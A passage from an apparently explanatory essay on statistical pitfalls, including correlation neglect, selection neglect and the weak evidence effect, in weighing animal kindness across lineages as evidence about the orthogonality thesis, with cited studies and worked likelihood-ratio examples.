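If the whole tree is 20 times as long as the branch, the ratio is 20. Adding enough species to double the tree's length raises the ratio to 40, even though milk and ear bones still evolved only once. Uyeda and colleagues accept that the coincidence would be informative if researchers chose traits without knowing which species had them. In practice, researchers often choose traits that already stand out in a particular group.

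A single family of animals can also create a pattern that seems to apply to many. One study of mammals linked group living to the evolution of larger brains. Basava and colleagues cite a later analysis of carnivores, including fossil species, which found that dogs and their relatives alone probably accounted for the link among carnivores.

Ignoring a common cause leads to a different kind of overcounting. Orloff and Bloom explain that likelihood ratios can be multiplied only when the observations are independent under each hypothesis. Five lineages that live in groups may have evolved concern separately, but group living made concern more likely in all of them. *Correlation Neglect in Belief Formation* (Enke and Zimmermann, 2019) reports experiments showing that people often double-count related information, as when several news outlets repeat the same story.

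People also tend to overlook cases missing from the evidence they see. Enke (2017), in *What You See Is All There Is*, found that some participants fully corrected for a biased selection of information, but many judged only by the information they saw. A list of kind animals leaves out the clever animals that are indifferent. Suppose concern has a probability of 0.45 under A and 0.4 under B. Each kind lineage still has a likelihood ratio of 1.125, but each indifferent one has a ratio of 0.55/0.6, or about 0.92. Five kind lineages alone would raise belief in A from 20% to 31%, but including five indifferent ones would raise it only to 23%.

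The opposite error is to treat weak evidence as no evidence, or even as evidence against a claim. Brown University (2011) describes experiments by the psychologists Philip Fernbach, Adam Darlow and Steven Sloman, in which people given weak evidence for a prediction sometimes thought the prediction less likely than people given none. *A pragmatic account of the weak evidence effect* (Barnett, Griffiths and Hawkins, 2021) argues that this can make sense when the evidence comes from an advocate, because a listener may suspect that an advocate with a stronger argument would have used it. It makes less sense for someone who has looked at all the evidence directly. Defenders of the orthogonality thesis make this error if they say that group living explains animal kindness and that the animals are therefore no evidence against the thesis. That would be true only if B predicted the kindness at least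 as strongly as A did. With a ratio of 1.125, each lineage should still change their belief a little.
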